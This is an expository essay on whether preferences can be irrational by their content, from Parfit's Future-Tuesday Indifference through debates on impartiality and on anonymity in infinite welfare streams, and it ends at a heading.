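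The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit called the man's attitude Future-Tuesday Indifference and concluded that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". If Parfit is right, a preference can be irrational because of its content, and Humeanism about preferences is false.

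### A consistent ranking

Let h(t) measure how good the man's experiences are on day t, with pain counting as negative. On day τ, he ranks his possible futures by the sum

U = w(τ)·h(τ) + w(τ+1)·h(τ+1) + w(τ+2)·h(τ+2) + …,

where the weight w(t) is 0 if t is a Tuesday later than τ, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the Tuesday operation causes 100 units of pain and the Wednesday one causes 1. On Monday, the first has a value of 0 and the second a value of −1, so he chooses the first. He is also indifferent between a coming Tuesday of agony and one of bliss. If he ranks gambles by the expected value of U, he satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a Humean can find no inconsistency in what he wants on Monday.

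His preferences do change at midnight, when Tuesday's weight rises from 0 to 1. Suppose he is booked for the Wednesday operation. On Monday the clinic offers to move him to Tuesday if he fills in a tedious form. He agrees, although the form causes him half a unit of discomfort. On Tuesday morning the clinic offers to move him back in return for 50 units of discomfort that day. He agrees again, because 50 + 1 is less than 100. He ends up with his original booking after 50.5 units of needless discomfort, which he could have avoided by foreseeing the second offer and turning down the first.

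This reversal might be what makes him seem irrational. We can remove it by giving every Tuesday a weight of 0 even while it is happening. His weights then never change, so his preferences are time consistent and the clinic can't exploit him. He is no longer quite the man Parfit described, but we can now consider the content of his preference separately from the change at midnight.

### Reasons for caring

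Parfit traced the Humean view to the idea that reasoning deals only with beliefs, which, unlike desires, can be true or false. He replied that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire may be irrational because it provides no reason for acting. He used "irrational" broadly to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

His standard permits many unusual preferences. Parfit held that people's reactions to sensations cannot be irrational, as when some love cold showers and others hate them, or when many can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind similar sounds. He also approved of Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea. Even choosing the worse of two pains can be rational for someone who wants to do penance or become tougher. Parfit objected to preferences that discriminate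 between equally bad pains because of a "purely positional" property that draws an arbitrary line.

For comparison, Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after it. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. His only reason is that the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Parfit thought this harder to defend than ordinary near bias, in which concern declines gradually with distance in time. It is hard to see why moving a pain from week 52 to week 53 should halve its importance.

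Parfit (1995), in *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, argued that the Tuesday man has a reason not to prefer the agony, because it will be much worse, and that its being on a Tuesday gives him no reason to prefer it. The agent who likes the world to point a certain way also has a preference that no reason supports, but she has no such reason against it. The Tuesday man's preference goes against a strong reason, which may be why he seems so much more clearly mistaken.

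In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit extended this into a general argument against subjectivism, the view that all our reasons for acting depend on our desires. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If our reasons depended only on what we now want, or would want after informed deliberation, a person who didn't care about future agony might have no such reason.
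3. So subjectivism is false.

The Tuesday man is the kind of person the second premise requires, because informed deliberation would not change what he wants.

### Street's defence

The philosopher Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, which Richard Chappell summarises in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street says Parfit's story could describe either of two people.

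The first is the man whose attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. If what he does on Monday seems wrong, that may be because he is imposing agony on someone who doesn't consent.

The second man, whom Street calls Indy, is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, even during Tuesdays. Some quirk of evolution might have given him a weekly cycle in which he becomes detached from pain. Street relies on Parfit's distinction between disliking a sensation, which is a direct reaction to it, and wanting not to be in the state of having a disliked sensation, which is a further desire that Parfit called meta-hedonic. On Tuesdays Indy lacks this further desire. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who stays detached from the searing pain of hot coals. Street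 argues that once we imagine Indy in this detail, he looks strange but not obviously irrational.

Street also offers an explanation for the opposite intuition, which Shemmer (2020) describes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. Nearly everyone wants to avoid future agony, so nearly everyone has a reason to avoid it that subjectivists can accept. People find it hard to imagine lacking this desire, and they wrongly conclude that the reason would remain without it. This may well be how the intuition arises, but that doesn't make it false. If agony were worth avoiding, people could come to believe so in the same way.

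### Chappell's third reading

Chappell objects that Indy is no longer a good test of the original question. If he calmly observes his pain on Tuesdays, an injury may be less bad for him then than the same injury on Wednesday. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore respond to a difference in how he feels, and anyone would rather be injured on a day when the injury won't make them suffer.

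On Chappell's own reading, the man has the same psychology every day and discounts Tuesday pain because it falls on a Tuesday. If he wrongly believes that today is Wednesday, his pain feels as bad as ever. To separate the two characters, Chappell offers them a choice involving a machine that can produce any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine makes him suffer intensely. It also convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
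- On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

A man who is really indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays chooses the first option. Chappell argues that either choice is a problem for Street. If Indy chooses the second, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and never was. He only seemed indifferent because, until now, he had never expected to suffer on them. If he chooses the first, he no longer seems reasonable.

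The dilemma shows that Indy seems sane largely because he doesn't suffer. It is less effective against a Humean who never relied on Indy's calm. This Humean can say that a man who picks the first option has made an appalling choice by our standards but has done exactly what he wanted.

The false belief about the date may be essential to the example. If being in agony always involves wanting it to stop, nobody can be in agony and indifferent to it on a day he knows is Tuesday. A man who is consistently indifferent must then either feel something milder than agony, as Indy does, or be mistaken about the day. This problem does not arise for Parfit's original man, because he wants the pain to stop once it has begun.

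### Can future desires give reasons now?

Sobel accepts that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid his future agony and argues that subjectivists can explain it. For Sobel, agony is a sensation that someone strongly dislikes, and there are good grounds for counting dislike as a kind of desire. The man will therefore have a desire-based reason on Tuesday to be free of the pain. Sobel adds a Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. So the man already has a reason on Monday to choose the milder operation.

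Chappell (2021) replies in *Parfit's Ethics* that this explains why the man has a reason to avoid the agony but not why he has a reason to want to avoid it. On Sobel's account, the content of a desire also makes no difference. A future desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it, would give him as strong a reason as an equally strong future desire to avoid the agony.

Shemmer, a subjectivist, thinks the transfer principle is unjustified. Sobel defends it by arguing that following it serves the agent's concerns, but this assumes that future concerns count now, which is the point in dispute. The principle also seems to require too much. If you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and live only to make money, a life that has no appeal to you now, the principle implies that you already have a reason to work towards your future fortune.

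Shemmer holds that only present desires are basic sources of reasons, but that they can support lasting policies about the future. Temptation and social pressure often make people misjudge how much they care about something. Someone who knows this about himself may adopt a policy of treating future reasons as present ones and protect it as a constitution protects certain laws. If repealing a law takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote against the law has three-quarters of its usual force. A protected policy similarly reduces the weight of opposing desires, even when the person has plenty of time to reconsider.

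In Shemmer's example, Ilya is 20 and about to go on a two-week road trip with friends. He expects them to urge him to drive too fast, and he knows that under their influence he will underestimate how much his future matters to him. He therefore decides beforehand to treat possible future agony as a reason to refuse, whatever he feels like doing at the time.

Shemmer does not discuss the Tuesday man, but the account implies that he has good reason to adopt a policy of ignoring his indifference to Tuesdays if he really cares about his whole life and the indifference is a distortion that arises whenever he makes plans. If he really doesn't care about Tuesdays, he has no such reason. Shemmer accepts results of this kind because people give very different weights to their future and we don't usually call them irrational for it. That seems true of smokers and careless climbers, but unlike the Tuesday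 man's, their attitudes don't depend on the day of the week.

### A defect by whose standards?

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) distinguishes desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims, from value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. On a value-based theory, the Tuesday man's unexplained exception is a defect of reason. A comparison with belief makes this view attractive. If a doctor gave no weight to blood tests done on Tuesdays, we would not accept her explanation that this is simply how she weighs evidence. In the 1995 interview, Parfit said that anyone who rejects reasons for caring should also reject reasons for believing, and might then as well give up philosophy and science.

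A Humean can answer that the doctor's habit gives her false beliefs about her patients, while the Tuesday man's indifference gives him none. He ends up with more pain, but that is a failure only if Tuesday pain counts, which he denies. A standard he doesn't share can explain why we would never want to be like him and would try to stop him from booking the operation, without showing that he has reasoned badly.

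The two sides debated this in the comments on Chappell's blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007). A sceptic wrote that nobody can reason about the world without some unproved assumptions, such as that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but that people can live perfectly well without assuming that any values are objective. Chappell asked whether the sceptic thought people *ought* to favour simpler hypotheses. He suggested that someone who already accepts rules about what to believe gives up little by accepting rules about what to want. The sceptic answered that the assumption about simplicity was a claim about what is likely, not about what anyone ought to believe.

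An intermediate position is the structural requirement to treat like cases alike, which Chappell describes in *Parfit's Ethics*. If pain is worth avoiding on other days, and it feels no different on Tuesdays, then it is worth avoiding on Tuesdays too. A subjectivist can accept this requirement because it rules out only a combination of desires. The requirement is most convincing if the man avoids pain on Wednesdays because of how it feels, since he would then be ignoring his own reason on Tuesdays. But he may reply that he never cared about how pain feels as such, only about how it feels on days other than Tuesday. To reject that reply, a critic must say that how pain feels matters and the weekday doesn't, which is a claim about value.

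The Humean's position is therefore consistent but hard to believe. Few people can regard the man's choice of agony as a harmless difference in taste, but that reaction is the only evidence against the Humean that doesn't already assume a value-based theory.

### Should goals be simple?

Simplicity might provide a standard that doesn't depend on judgements of value. Scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, and they distrust exceptions added only to save a theory. By analogy, a rational agent's goals should not contain ad hoc exceptions. "Avoid pain" is a simpler goal than "avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays". *Examples of Irrational Desires* presents a version of this argument, in which the man's desires would be more coherent if he valued pleasure on future Tuesdays as he does on other days.

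One commenter replied that the argument has no natural stopping point. If it is simpler to care about every day than about six days in seven, it is simpler still to care about everyone's happiness, then about every organism's, and then about every emotion, not just happiness. This process ends with the simplest preference, which ranks every outcome equally. Requiring invariance under every permutation of outcomes has the same result. Chappell answered that some distinctions matter, such as the one between happiness and misery, and that the task is to decide which distinctions do. This answer is reasonable, but it means that simplicity is no longer the standard.

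Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle raises a further difficulty. Goodman called something grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't justify this expectation, because someone with a different vocabulary would need a date to define "green". If "bleen" means the same as "grue" with the two colours swapped, someone who grew up with those two words would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

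The same trick works for goals. Call a pain a *tain* if it occurs on a Tuesday and a *dain* if it occurs on any other day. A man who never gives any weight to pain on Tuesdays then has the simple goal "avoid dains". The rest of us have to say "avoid dains and tains", which looks like two concerns joined together.

One reply is that pain is a more natural category than dain. A prisoner without a calendar can tell that he is in pain but not that he is in dain, and all pains resemble one another in how they feel. But a pain on Wednesday also resembles a pleasure on Wednesday in its date. We ignore that resemblance because we think feelings matter and dates don't, so this reply again depends on a judgement about value.

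Two people who disagree about whether emeralds are green or grue can wait until the date passes and examine some new ones. If they disagree about whether to avoid all pains or only dains, no observation would settle it, since both can already predict exactly how much next Tuesday will hurt. Unless there are truths about what is worth wanting, a complicated goal can't be wrong in the way a complicated theory can.

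### Tuesdays and birthdays

The man whose weights never change prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, but if both come a day later, he prefers the mild pain. His preferences therefore violate weak invariance under a one-day delay, although a one-week delay never changes how he ranks the options.

The man in Strotz's example, who wants his champagne on his birthday, breaks the symmetry more thoroughly. Leap years aside, only delays of whole years leave all his comparisons unchanged, but nobody thinks he is irrational. On his birthday he sees friends and keeps up a custom, and champagne is more fun then. The Tuesday man can't give a reason like this. If he is on a ship near the International Date Line, an hour of agony counts for nothing to him on the side where it is Tuesday, and counts in full on the side where it is still Monday.

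A special attitude to Tuesdays can be harmless if there is a suitable reason for it. A commenter on *Examples of Irrational Desires* imagined someone who schedules all his unpleasant tasks for Tuesday so that they spoil only one day a week. The choice of day is arbitrary, but he has to pick one. Chappell agreed that this would be rational, because only the means is arbitrary, not what the man ultimately wants. The man would still prefer a Tuesday with less suffering to one with more.

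Another commenter asked whether it would be irrational to prefer redheads to blondes. Chappell distinguished tastes, which are facts about what someone enjoys or finds attractive, from preferences, which rank options. A taste can give a reason for a preference, so someone who enjoyed massages more on Tuesdays would have a reason to book them then. The Tuesday man has no such taste, since pain feels just as bad to him on Tuesdays.

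Preferences can also be symmetrical and still seem irrational. The Tuesday man could treat all future days alike by giving each a weight of 0, so that he cared about no future agony. He could also give every day a weight of −1 and seek out pain. Chappell says in *Parfit's Ethics* that becoming indifferent to all future agony would only make the original mistake worse.

Parfit judged a similar case about other people differently. His Within-a-Mile Altruist gives generously to the victims of a fire or flood less than a mile from his home but gives nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about people more than a mile away, not as a policy to limit his spending. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called this pattern of concern irrational but wrote that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". So on Parfit's view, the altruist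 could avoid being irrational by ceasing to care about his neighbours as well.

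## Exchanging persons: impartiality and self-concern

Parfit judges people who care only about themselves less harshly than people who care only about those within a mile of them. This is puzzling, because a stranger's pain hurts as much as one's own, just as pain a mile and a quarter away hurts as much as pain nearby.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, treated self-concern and impatience alike. He thought it as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic that one ought not to prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, or one's own smaller good to another person's greater good. He reasoned that a person's good as a whole consists of goods at different moments, just as universal good consists of the goods of different individuals, and that equal parts of either whole have equal importance wherever they occur.

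Let (a, b) be an outcome that gives Ann a units of well-being and Ben b units. Strong invariance under exchanging their positions requires (a, b) ∼ (b, a). Suppose Ann's utility function is a + b/4, so she counts Ben's well-being at a quarter of her own. She values (8, 4) at 9 and (4, 8) at 6, so she is not indifferent between them. She also violates weak invariance, which would require that if she prefers (8, 4) to (4, 8), she also prefers (4, 8) to (8, 4). In this respect self-concern is further from symmetry than impatience, since an exponential discounter's preferences are weakly invariant under delay. But Ann's preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a critic needs a further reason why exchanging two people should make no difference to her.

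Sidgwick admitted that he could not refute every egoist. If an egoist claims that her happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", he can answer that anyone else's equal happiness is just as good from that point of view. But if she says only that her own happiness is her ultimate end, he has no argument against her. Broad (1971), in *Self and others*, also regards egoism as consistent. It gives each person a different ultimate end, whereas impartial benevolence gives everyone the same one. Sidgwick concluded that self-interest and impartiality are both rational. *Three Methods and a Dualism*, by Skorupski, describes this result as an irreducible "dualism of the practical reason".

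### "I" and "now"

Sidgwick also used the comparison in the other direction, arguing that an egoist who asks why she should sacrifice her happiness for someone else's should be ready to explain why she should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one later. Parfit developed this into an objection to the Self-interest Theory, which he compared with two rivals.

| Theory | What a person has most reason to do | Neutral between persons | Neutral between times |
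|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralism | Whatever is best for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest Theory | Whatever is best for herself over her whole life | No | Yes |
| Present-aim Theory | Whatever best fulfils her present desires | No | No |

Parfit (1982) points out in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that moralists attack the Self-interest Theory as Egoism, while followers of Hume attack it as Prudence. Its defender has to tell the moralist that a reason can hold for one person and not for others. But someone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?", and "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person. Parfit argues that if a reason can hold for one person and not for others, it can also hold for her at one time and not at others. The defender could insist that reasons hold at all times, but then the moralist can insist that they hold for all persons.

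The difficulty is clearest when the defender tries to criticise someone who is near-biased. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man called Proximus, who knowingly and without regret postpones pains even though this makes them worse. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful because it is further in the future. However, a self-interested critic can't use this objection, because a pain is also no less painful because it is someone else's. She might reply that another person's pain will not hurt *her*, while her own later pain will. Parfit agrees, but says this shows only that persons and times are different things, not that a difference between persons matters while a difference between times does not.

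A similar problem arises with ideals. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects that in twenty years he will value security and status. If the man's good consists in fulfilling his desires over his whole life, then under the Self-interest Theory he should give his future ideals equal weight, even if he now finds them contemptible. He might do so out of modesty, because his present ideals could be mistaken. But then he should also give weight to the ideals of other people who are as likely to be right as he is.

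Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel used it to argue for concern for others. He thought that someone who ignores other people fails to see herself as one person among many, just as someone who ignores her future fails to see the present as one time among many. Parfit mainly used the comparison to argue for the Present-aim Theory, on which reasons depend on what people now want. He considered it absurd to care only about how one feels at the moment. Someone in agony who did so would press a button to stop it, even if it would return within minutes and last for fifty years, and even if another minute of endurance would end it for good. Most people now want to avoid those fifty years, so under the Present-aim Theory they should not press the button.

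Neither conclusion makes Ann irrational unless she defends her temporal neutrality with an argument that applies equally to persons. If she favours herself simply because she wants to, the Present-aim Theory permits it, but it also permits her to care more about her friends or her work.

### Sacrifice and compensation

The usual reply to Parfit is that persons are separate in a way that times within a life are not. Sidgwick himself called the distinction between individuals "real and fundamental" and saw no way to prove that a rational agent must set it aside. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, explains the difference in terms of compensation. Ann is compensated for enduring two units of pain at the dentist if this saves her five units next year. If she endures two units to spare Ben five, she gets nothing unless he returns the favour. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, relies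 on the separateness of persons when he denies that larger gains to many can justify sacrifices imposed on a few.

One could object that today's Ann gets nothing either, since next year's Ann is the one who avoids the pain. Brink answers that if we count parts of a life separately, we have no good place to stop dividing it. A momentary slice of Ann does not last long enough to be compensated for anything. Longer parts overlap. Today belongs to Ann's week, month and year, and a sacrifice made today may be compensated within the year but not within the week. Brink compares these parts to the strands of a rope and treats the whole person as the natural unit. Today's Ann can act on behalf of that person, much as officials act on behalf of a nation.

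This is a good reason to count compensation by whole lives, but it doesn't show that compensation matters. A neutralist will say that Ben's five units are worth Ann's loss of two whether or not anyone repays her. Brink's argument therefore explains why someone might combine self-concern with temporal neutrality, but it gives the neutralist no reason to do so.

Adams (1989) doubts that the Self-interest Theory needs a special argument for distinguishing between persons and times, although he doesn't find the theory plausible. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for that distinction because he thinks it is obviously right. A believer in the Self-interest Theory thinks the distinction between persons and times is obviously right too. Adams seems right that the dispute rests on intuition. Although the words "I" and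 "now" work alike, this doesn't show that persons and times have the same importance, just as the symmetry of physical laws doesn't show what anyone should want.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi based impartiality on the theory of rational choice under risk. He introduced the idea briefly in a 1953 paper, *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, and developed it in 1955. In his argument, an impartial observer compares ways of arranging society.

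1. The observer knows how each of n people would fare under each arrangement, but not which of them he is.
2. By the principle of indifference, he gives himself a 1/n chance of being each person.
3. He satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and he judges each position by the preferences of the person who occupies it.
4. So he ranks arrangements by the average utility (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

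Suppose one arrangement gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 10, and another gives them 31, 1 and 1. Someone who maximizes average utility chooses the second, because its average is 11 rather than 10. He is indifferent to which of the three receives 31, so his preferences are strongly invariant under every exchange of persons.

Many other rankings have the same symmetry. One could rank the arrangements by their lowest utility (10 in the first and 1 in the second) or by the sum of the square roots of the utilities (about 9.5 and 7.6). Both rules favour the first arrangement. Harsanyi gets the average only by treating the choice as a gamble and applying expected utility theory.

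The numbers in the example are utilities, so they already take account of how much people dislike risk. If they were instead incomes in thousands of dollars, and everyone's utility were the logarithm of that number, the averages would be about 2.30 and 1.14, and the observer would choose equality. He also has to measure everyone's utility on a common scale. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the unit for each person's utility is arbitrary. Doubling the first person's unit halves that person's numbers and changes the averages to 8.3 and 5.8, which reverses the choice. An argument for average utility therefore needs comparisons between people that the axioms don't provide.

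The observer is also indifferent to how fairly people get their shares. Suppose only one of two equally needy people can have a medicine. The observer considers the two outcomes equally good, so by the independence axiom he considers a coin toss between them no better than giving the medicine to either person outright. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. Harsanyi doubted that this matters, and added that the accident of being born as one person or another already works as a lottery.

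### Rawls's objection to equal chances

Rawls used a similar device to choose principles of justice. People in what he called the original position decide behind a veil of ignorance, which hides facts such as their class and talents. He denied that they should assume an equal chance of being anybody, because they have no objective grounds for that assumption. Since they can't estimate the probabilities and the choice will shape their whole lives, they should make the worst position as good as possible. In the example they choose 10, 10, 10, because the worst-off person gets 10 instead of 1. Rawls compared shares of liberties, income and other widely useful goods instead of utilities, but the reasoning is the same.

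*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) describes the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls as a disagreement between two rules for choice under ignorance, Laplace's principle of indifference and the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst result. Swapping people's names doesn't change the ranking under either rule, so symmetry between persons gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Harsanyi's use of Laplace's rule depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities. Suppose the equal arrangement gives everyone 12 instead of 10. If the observer gives each person an equal chance, he expects 11 from the unequal society and prefers equality. If he gives each social class an equal chance, the unequal society offers an even chance of 31 or 1, so he expects 16 from it and prefers it. The natural reason for counting persons is the moral one that everyone matters equally, however many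 others share their class, but this gives the observer no evidence about who he is likely to be.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone following the rule turns down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls could answer that he never meant the rule for everyday risks with known probabilities. But even behind the veil, the rule requires choosing (10, 10, 10) over (9.9, 1,000, 1,000), which few people would do for themselves.

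The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances but lets the people behind the veil give extra weight to the worse positions. For example, they could value the unequal arrangement at the guaranteed 1 plus the possible gain of 30 weighted by the square of its probability. This gives 1 + 30·(1/3)², or about 4.3, so they choose equality. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* objects that the assumption of equal chances is untenable for Rawls's question about distribution.

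Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, argues that neither Harsanyi nor Rawls makes a mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonal concern for the sum of people's interests, while Rawls leaves them out to protect the separateness of persons. This seems right, and it explains why neither argument persuades a self-interested agent. Suppose Ann knows that she is the first of the three people. She is certain to get 31 from the unequal arrangement and 10 from the equal one. To give herself a one-third chance of being each person, she would have to ignore what she knows, and self-interest gives her no reason to do that.

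Harsanyi did not claim otherwise. Heath (1988) explains that Harsanyi distinguished a person's own preferences from her moral preferences, and stipulated equal chances to make the moral ones impartial. The equal chances follow from a decision to be impartial, so if Ann has not made that decision, the argument doesn't show that she has reasoned badly.

### When the evaluator changes places too

Ann fails the symmetry test because the test moves well-being between her and Ben but leaves her as the judge. Suppose that Ben is just like her and ranks outcomes by b + a/4. Ann prefers (8, 4) to (4, 8) because the values are 9 and 6. If we exchange the positions and also make Ben the judge, he prefers (4, 8) to (8, 4), again by 9 to 6. The pattern as a whole has not changed. In symbols, where g exchanges Ann and Ben,

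x ≿ y for Ann if and only if gx ≿ gy for Ben.

This is the counterpart of time invariance, which requires a ranking to stay the same when the rewards and the moment of evaluation move together. Of the other conditions in Halevy's analysis of time, stationarity corresponds to exchanging the outcomes while keeping the judge fixed. Time consistency corresponds to changing the judge while keeping the outcomes fixed, which requires Ann and Ben to agree.

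| How they rank outcomes | Unchanged when only the outcomes are exchanged | Unchanged when outcomes and judge are exchanged | Ann and Ben agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both add up well-being | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each counts the other at a quarter | No | Yes | No |
| Both count Ben at a quarter | No | No | Yes |
| Ann adds up well-being, Ben looks only at the worse-off person | Yes | No | No |

As with time, any two of the conditions imply the third. People who favour themselves to the same degree therefore cannot satisfy the first condition, because they would also have to agree about which outcomes are better, and favouring themselves makes them disagree.

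An argument for agreement would complete the case for impartiality. The argument about time was that someone whose ranking changes as the present moves may pay for an exchange and then pay again to undo it. Disagreement between people can also leave them worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben can each either keep one unit of well-being or give the other two. Ann values two units for Ben as much as half a unit for herself, so she keeps hers, and Ben does the same. Each ends up with one unit when both could have had two. But the person who pays twice loses only through her own choices, whereas Ann can't get two units just by acting differently, because that depends on Ben. She has a good reason to make an enforceable agreement with him, but she can do this without caring about him any more than before.

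### Universalizability

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that the logic of moral language leads from a rule about similar cases to impartial preferences. Under this rule, which he called universalizability, anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case exactly like it, no matter who is in which position. Sidgwick had earlier stated a version of the rule, that an act can't be right for one person and wrong for another merely because they are different people. However, he thought that the principle "does not give complete guidance" and mainly puts the burden of proof on someone who treats another person in a way he would complain about if it were done to him.

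Hare thought it could do more. In an example from *Moral Thinking* (1981), someone wants to move another person's bicycle to park a car. With Ann as the driver and Ben as the cyclist, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ann judges that she ought to move the bicycle.
2. By universalizability, she must judge that someone ought to move it in an exactly similar case in which she is the cyclist and has Ben's wishes.
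3. A moral judgement is a prescription, so if she is sincere she must want people to act on it in both cases.
4. If she fully imagines being in Ben's position, she will form a wish about what happens to her there that is as strong as his actual wish.
5. She must therefore weigh his wish against hers as if both were her own. If parking matters 5 to her and leaving the bicycle alone matters 2 to him, she should move it. If the numbers were reversed, she should leave it.

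Applied to everyone affected, this method favours whatever satisfies people's preferences most on the whole, which for a fixed population agrees with Harsanyi's average.

Step two exchanges the persons and the judge together. Ann can pass that test without being impartial, because the rule "everyone should count other people at a quarter" applies to Ben as it does to her. Impartiality comes from steps three and four, which require one judge to want the same thing in both positions, and Ann may deny that she has to. A chess player can see that her opponent has reason to take her queen without wanting him to, and Ann can likewise accept that Ben has reason to favour himself without wanting him to succeed.

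Hare could reply that Ann is then talking about reasons of self-interest and has not made a moral judgement. That may be so, but she need not make one, and Hare accepted that a person who never makes moral judgements can be consistent. Step four is also open to doubt, because Ann can know exactly how much Ben minds and still care less about an imaginary case in which she is the cyclist than about the actual one in which she needs to park.

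Universalizability excludes some forms of partiality. If Ann claims that everybody, including Ben, ought to put her first simply because she is Ann, she has to point to a difference between her and Ben that would also justify putting someone else first if they were in her position. A parent who says that parents should favour their own children doesn't have this problem, because the rule gives other parents the same permission. Broad regards common-sense morality as largely of this kind, with special obligations that depend on how people are related. But universalizability is a condition on moral judgements, not preferences, so it doesn't apply if Ann merely wants everyone to put her first and doesn't claim that they ought to.

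## Infinite futures: when symmetry conflicts with making everyone better off

A planner choosing for two people, Ann and Ben, can be impartial by adding up their well-being. The total stays the same if they swap levels of well-being, and it rises whenever one of them gains and the other doesn't lose. This works for any finite number of people or generations. With infinitely many generations, the total is often infinite, and treating everyone alike can conflict with making people better off.

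Let x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) be a stream that gives the well-being of each generation in order. The conflict is between two requirements on rankings of streams:

- Anonymity: exchanging the positions of generations leaves a stream equally good. This is strong invariance, with permutations of the generations as the transformations.
- The Pareto condition: in its weak form, a stream is better than another if it is better for every generation. In its strong form, it only has to be better for some generations and worse for none.

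### Rearranging a half into three quarters

In the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …), every second generation does well, while in (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …), three out of four do. Generations 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in the second stream and nobody is worse off, so the second is better by strong Pareto. But it is also a rearrangement of the first. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can move the first 1 in one stream to the place of the first 1 in the other, the second to the place of the second, and so on, then do the same with the 0s, filling every place exactly once. Anonymity under all permutations therefore makes the two streams equally good, so no ranking can satisfy both anonymity of this kind and strong Pareto.

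Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, trace this conflict to a 1995 paper by Luc Van Liedekerke. They also give a version of an argument by Amanda Askell that weak invariance, under which rearranging both streams in the same way never changes their ranking, doesn't remove the conflict if the ranking is complete. Consider three streams:

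- w = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- v = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- w⁻ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on exchanges w and v. Doing these swaps twice restores the original order, so a complete, transitive and weakly invariant ranking must have w ∼ v. Leaving generation 1 alone and swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on exchanges v and w⁻, so v ∼ w⁻ for the same reason. By transitivity, w ∼ w⁻. But w is better than w⁻ by strong Pareto, because generation 1 has one more unit and nobody has less.

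### Finite anonymity and continuity

Economists usually avoid the conflict by requiring only finite anonymity, which covers permutations that move finitely many generations. The planner must then be indifferent to swapping the first generation with the millionth, but need not be indifferent to a permutation that moves every generation.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, asked how far axioms for an endless future force a planner to be impatient. One of his results, which he attributed to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity (reported in Lauwers (2014), *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*). Here two streams are close if the largest difference between them in any period is small. Continuity implies that if a sequence of streams, all exactly as good as x, comes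 arbitrarily close to z, then z is exactly as good as x.

A short proof uses a stream that starts with one generation with well-being 1, followed by blocks of generations. Block n contains n generations with well-being 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n.

1. Rearrange generation 1 and block n so that generation 1 has 0 and the block has 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. By finite anonymity, the new stream is as good as the original.
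2. Every generation in the block has gained only 1/n. As n grows, the rearranged streams approach one in which generation 1 falls to 0 and nobody else gains anything.
3. By continuity, that stream is also as good as the original.
4. By strong Pareto it is worse, because generation 1 has lost a unit.

If generation 1 loses one unit and n later generations each gain 1/n of a unit, the gains add up to one unit however large n is. When n is 1,000, for example, a thousand generations gain a thousandth each. Under the continuity axiom, these gains count as negligible because each is small. This looks like a good reason to reject the axiom, because an impartial planner should care how many generations gain as well as how much each one gains.

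### Why no utility function will do

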